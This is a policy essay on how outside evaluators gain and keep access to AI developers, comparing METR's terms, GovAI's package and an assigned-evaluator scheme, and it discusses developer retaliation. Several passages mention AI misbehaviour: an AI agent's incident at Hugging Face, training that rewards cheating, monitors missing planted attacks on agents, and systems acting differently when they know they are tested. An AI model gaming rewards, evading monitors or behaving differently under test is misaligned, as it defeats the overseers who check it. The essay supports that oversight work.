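On July 28, 2026, METR proposed terms for investigations after an AI agent has misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner than a full one.

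A rule that grants access after every serious incident gives the developer less say over when outsiders come in, but the evaluator has to know that an incident happened. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside the company, whereas a failure of internal monitoring may not. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators would depend on the developer to report many such events.

Two of the general terms METR proposed in October are relevant to retaliation by developers. Private interviews with staff make it harder for a developer to punish an employee for what she told an evaluator. Openness about limits on access lets outsiders see when a developer has reduced an evaluator's access, though the developer may face no consequences for doing so.

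METR can propose terms but not impose them. It wanted to carry out "a broad survey of misalignment" at OpenAI, according to an OpenAI footnote that Mowshowitz quotes, but had to settle for a single training run.

### GovAI's package

Charnock and colleagues' recommendations, which come largely from GovAI, go further. They include continuous assessment, staff-level access and a detailed public report at least every quarter. California's SB 53 also makes quarterly the default interval for developers' reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. The developer could redact narrow categories of sensitive information from the public report, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

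The developer would then publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects the others. A senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would be accountable for that response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The most serious would eventually go to the government in a largely unredacted report.

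This package would make it harder for a developer to drop an evaluator quietly. A continuous assessment has no end date, so the developer has to end it openly instead of letting it expire. If an evaluator publishes every quarter, readers will also notice a missing report within about three months.

Other industries have similar arrangements. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps permanent staff at banks with over $500 billion in assets. But a developer that volunteered for continuous assessment could probably remove its evaluators, which a nuclear plant can't do with its inspectors. The package gives little detail on how a developer may end the arrangement, and mentions terms for revoking access only as a security measure. It also doesn't specify how serious a concern must be before evaluators escalate it. Charnock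 and colleagues admit that developers may be unwilling to accept reports to the government while assessments remain voluntary.

### The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system that doesn't rely on the developer's consent. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI need independent evaluation, and companies pay fees into a common fund.
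2. Qualified evaluators bid for the work by submitting a plan, which states the question, the version of the system, the methods, and the access they need and for how long. The fund's administrator picks one.
3. An oversight body checks that the requested access is proportionate to the question and the risk.
4. A company that objects to a request has to suggest an alternative, as platforms must under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a final and binding decision.
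5. The company can fix the problems that the evaluator reports or dispute the findings. The evaluator retests any fixes, a panel of other evaluators examines technical disputes, and unresolved issues stay on the record.

The report then goes to different audiences in different versions:

| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The company and the oversight body | The full report, including confidential evidence |
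| A regulator or court | The full report, where the company has to take corrective action |
| Arbitrators and review panels | The parts relevant to the dispute |
| Businesses that use the model | Findings about their own use, without the developer's secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous results combined from many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations |

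In this system, a developer needs the arbitrator's agreement to reduce an evaluator's access, and withholding evidence without that agreement would not get the developer a passing result.

That security would limit what the public learns. A short statement would tell outside researchers much less than METR's public reports do, and they couldn't check the evaluator's reasoning. Kalkar and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the necessary institutions, including the oversight body and the fund administrator, don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. They set no deadline for arbitration, although they note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If a dispute takes that long, the evaluator may win access to a model the company has already replaced.

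### A legal minimum or a standard contract

A legal minimum for outside evaluators' access applies to developers that would never have volunteered it, and they can't negotiate it away. It also helps developers that would have volunteered, because their competitors have to accept the same cost and embarrassment.

But detailed legal rules could lock in today's evaluation methods, which aren't very good. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Charnock's co-authors, said evaluations become less accurate as they extend from single models to groups of AI agents.

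The parties can revise a standard contract much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and a template saves them from drafting each agreement from scratch. But no developer has to sign it. It would be sensible for the law to set the few rules that don't depend on evaluation methods, such as a ban on ending access because of a finding, a duty to give written reasons, and a requirement that a neutral person settle disputes. The contract could then list the systems and tools the evaluator can use.

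### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Developers have good arguments for choosing their own evaluators. They can pick someone who understands their systems and whom they trust with secrets, and that trust may be why Anthropic showed METR so much. A developer that has to admit an evaluator it didn't choose might show them only what the law requires.

The case against letting companies choose their evaluators is that they will look for lenient ones. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

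Assignment prevents this only if the company can't keep rejecting evaluators. If one of four qualified evaluators is lenient and an administrator draws one of the four at random, the company has a 25% chance of getting the lenient one. That chance rises to 50% if the company may reject one evaluator and have the administrator draw again from the rest, and to 75% if it may reject two. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let a company challenge an assignment only over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications.

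Under the proposal, the administrator would first check each bidder's methods, expertise and security, then rotate assignments or hold a competition among those that qualify. This suits AI better than a pure lottery like the one in Gujarat, because evaluators differ so much in what they can do. With only two or three qualified bidders, though, a developer could still guess which one would be assigned.

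With pooled funding, an evaluator no longer depends on one company's fees. The American body that oversees auditors already collects fees from listed companies, and drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their products since 1992. Under the proposal, evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found, because paying them more for finding more failures would give them a reason to exaggerate. They also couldn't sell a company advice on fixing the problems they had found, which could be difficult for a consultancy like Accenture.

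A voluntary fund is less secure. Meta created a trust for its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and initially gave it $130 million for six years. Meta can't dismiss a troublesome board member unless a separate group of trustees agrees, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

Pooled funding would do little for METR, which takes no payment from developers. A developer puts pressure on METR by controlling its access, so a fund would protect METR only if it came with a right to finish the work.

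### Confidential reports and public ones

A confidential report can give an authority all the evidence, but the authority may do nothing, and the public might never find out. A public report puts more pressure on the developer but is more likely to expose its secrets.

Whether evaluators report publicly or confidentially also affects how easily a developer can hide retaliation. If a developer ends an evaluator's access a week after she publishes a critical report, anyone can compare the dates. If she had sent a confidential warning instead, the same decision might look like the routine end of a project. An authority that receives confidential reports should therefore also learn when a developer ends or reduces an evaluator's access.

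It seems best to give the full evidence to an authority and a meaningful account of it to the public. Charnock and colleagues warn that announcing only that a review took place could create a false sense of security. Readers also need to know how far the results apply beyond the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, asks evaluators to describe the context of their measurements in enough detail for readers to judge this.

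### Notice, reasons and a public record

An evaluator who gets 30 days' notice that her access will end can finish her tests, save her notes in the agreed place and challenge the decision while she still has access. Requiring the developer to give its reasons in writing makes it harder for the developer to change its explanation later. If it cites a staffing shortage in May, it will struggle to convince an arbitrator in July that the real reason was security.

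A developer could still suspend an evaluator's access immediately for a reason such as a stolen login, but the rule could require it to show evidence of the problem to a neutral person within a few days. If the developer had no evidence, the evaluator would get her access back, and the engagement would be extended to make up for the lost time. The rule should cover any substantial reduction in access, because a developer could otherwise leave her login active but remove everything useful it gave her access to.

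Lawmakers could go further and presume that a cut in access soon after an adverse finding is retaliation unless the developer proves otherwise. This would help because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own motives. But an evaluator who expected to lose access for a legitimate reason might rush out a critical finding to gain this protection. The developer should therefore be able to defeat the presumption with records from before the finding, such as those showing it had already decided to close the project.

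Access rules could require public notice when an evaluation stops, so that none ends without the public knowing. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that lets a developer block the findings but still requires disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. They rightly don't recommend letting developers block findings, since the public would learn that an assessment took place but not what a damaging report had found. The clause would still be better than no disclosure.

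Readers may assume the worst when they see such a notice, even if the evaluator ran out of staff. That could make developers reluctant to start an evaluation. Publishing the same notice for every evaluation that ends would help. The notice would state who ended the evaluation, whether the evaluator had finished, and whether she had already submitted findings, none of which reveals a trade secret.

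### Testing without seeing secrets

Developers would have less reason to refuse access if an evaluator could test a model without learning how it works. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator writes a test, and the developer runs it on versions of the model saved during training and returns the results. Charnock and colleagues suggest this as an early step before evaluators inspect the training process directly. It requires few resources and can run alongside training, but the developer sees the test, and the evaluator has to trust the developer to run it properly.

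Access rules could also let an evaluator read a random sample of the exercises used to train a model. Charnock and colleagues explain that these exercises are sensitive mainly in bulk. From a sample, the evaluator could find out whether training rewards cheating without learning enough to copy the model. She would have to draw the sample herself, because a developer could leave out the worst exercises.

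A more ambitious approach lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer her questions. It uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. The developer loads the encrypted model and the evaluator loads her encrypted questions. Both check in advance which program will run, and the enclave releases only the result they agreed on, such as the percentage of dangerous questions the model answered.

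The developer could still cheat by loading a safer model into the enclave than the one its customers use. To let the evaluator detect this, the developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator then checks that the model in the enclave and the one customers use both have that fingerprint. Checking the model customers use may require access to the developer's servers.

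Hiding an evaluator's questions from the developer makes retaliation harder, because a developer that doesn't know what she is testing can't cut off her access before she gets a result or train the model to pass. A program that both sides have agreed on can reject questions outside the scope, so the developer doesn't have to watch her work to know she is following the rules.

But evaluators can use an enclave to answer only the questions that somebody thought of beforehand. They can't use it to read an engineer's worrying note or ask the engineer what it meant. The largest models also run on many chips at once, which makes them harder to seal off. And the developer can still refuse to load the model, although it would have trouble justifying that by citing trade secrets.

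### Companies' objections

Even with such methods, broad access puts trade secrets at risk, especially when evaluators talk to staff, who may reveal something by accident. Kalkar and colleagues concede that nobody has established how much protection companies' information needs. Companies won't grant access if there is too little, but they can use too much to suppress findings. An arbitrator who can read a disputed passage in confidence would help in individual cases by judging whether a redaction protects a trade secret or just hides something embarrassing.

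Security is also a reasonable concern. METR reports in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that outside experts advise it on security, that it runs security tests and audits at least once a year, and that an automated system escalates any security alert left unresolved for 12 hours. This is METR's own account, and smaller evaluators may not be able to afford the same precautions. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body check evaluators' security and withdraw the status of those that mishandle secrets. This would protect developers without letting them use their own security reviews as a veto.

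Evaluations also take up staff time. Engineers must explain systems and supervise access, lawyers must review documents, and evaluators' attacks on a live monitoring system can set off false alarms. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a dedicated contact person and labeling the evaluators' activity so that staff can filter out the alarms. The label must stay hidden from the people and software being tested, or they may behave differently. These demands would be harder on smaller companies, which is a good argument for charging them lower fees.

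A waiting period could keep evaluators from taking what they know straight to a rival. But in California, where several leading developers are based, courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from taking another job, so a waiting period there might need its own law. A less drastic rule would keep each evaluator away from information unrelated to her assignment.

The uneven quality of evaluators is perhaps the hardest objection to dismiss, given what Reuel says about the state of the science. A bad evaluation can damage a careful company or reassure the public about a reckless one. Kalkar and colleagues propose testing evaluators on simulated cases, if possible without telling them which cases are simulated. The oversight body would also review samples of evaluators' work, make evaluators redo unsupported analyses at their own expense, and stop giving new assignments to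 those with serious or repeated failures. A developer can fairly ask for these checks, but uneven quality doesn't justify letting it approve reports about itself.

### One dispute under three designs

An evaluator has six months to test how well a developer monitors its AI agents. In the third month she reports that the monitoring missed 40 of 100 planted attacks. A week later her login stops working, and the developer tells her it is reorganizing its security.

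Under a voluntary arrangement, she can ask for her access back, but the developer doesn't have to answer. Her non-disclosure agreement still binds her and may prevent her from publishing the number or even saying that the evaluation ended early. She also can't check whether the developer has fixed the monitoring. If she complains publicly, other developers may stop inviting her.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face incident, made a similar point, praising the investigators' work but writing that their access to future incidents depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. A developer that denies an evaluator access risks some bad press, or none if nobody knew about the evaluation.

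Suppose a developer suspends an evaluator's access without notice, though her contract requires 30 days' notice, written reasons and a decision by an arbitrator within two weeks. The developer has broken the contract unless it had a security emergency. If it can show that a stranger used her password, the arbitrator lets the suspension stand until she has a new login. If its only reason is a plan to reorganize, the arbitrator restores her access and extends it by the number of days she lost.

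The contract must let the arbitrator restore access, because compensation would be of little use to an unpaid evaluator who has lost no income. The contract should also let her publish the outcome, since arbitration is usually private. With these terms, the developer has little to gain from cutting her off in the third month, but it can wait until the sixth month and decline to renew without penalty under the contract.

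When the law requires audits by an assigned evaluator, a developer gains nothing by waiting, because it will need another audit and can't choose who does it. To replace the current evaluator, it must document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, so a reorganization isn't sufficient grounds. If it defies the arbitrator and keeps the evaluator out, it will miss the audit deadline, and the regulator can penalize it.

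If she does have a conflict of interest, such as a husband who owns shares in the developer, she has to leave. But her finding can still be checked, because the oversight body has her report and the evidence behind it, and the administrator can pay another evaluator to repeat the 100 attacks. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for such work and give neither the companies nor the original evaluator a veto over it.

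The developer could still use objections to delay, then release a new model and claim that the evaluator's finding is out of date. The law could presume that the finding applies to the new model until the developer shows that it has changed the monitoring. It would be harder to stop the developer from telling its engineers to answer only the exact questions the evaluator asks, because she might never learn what they left out.
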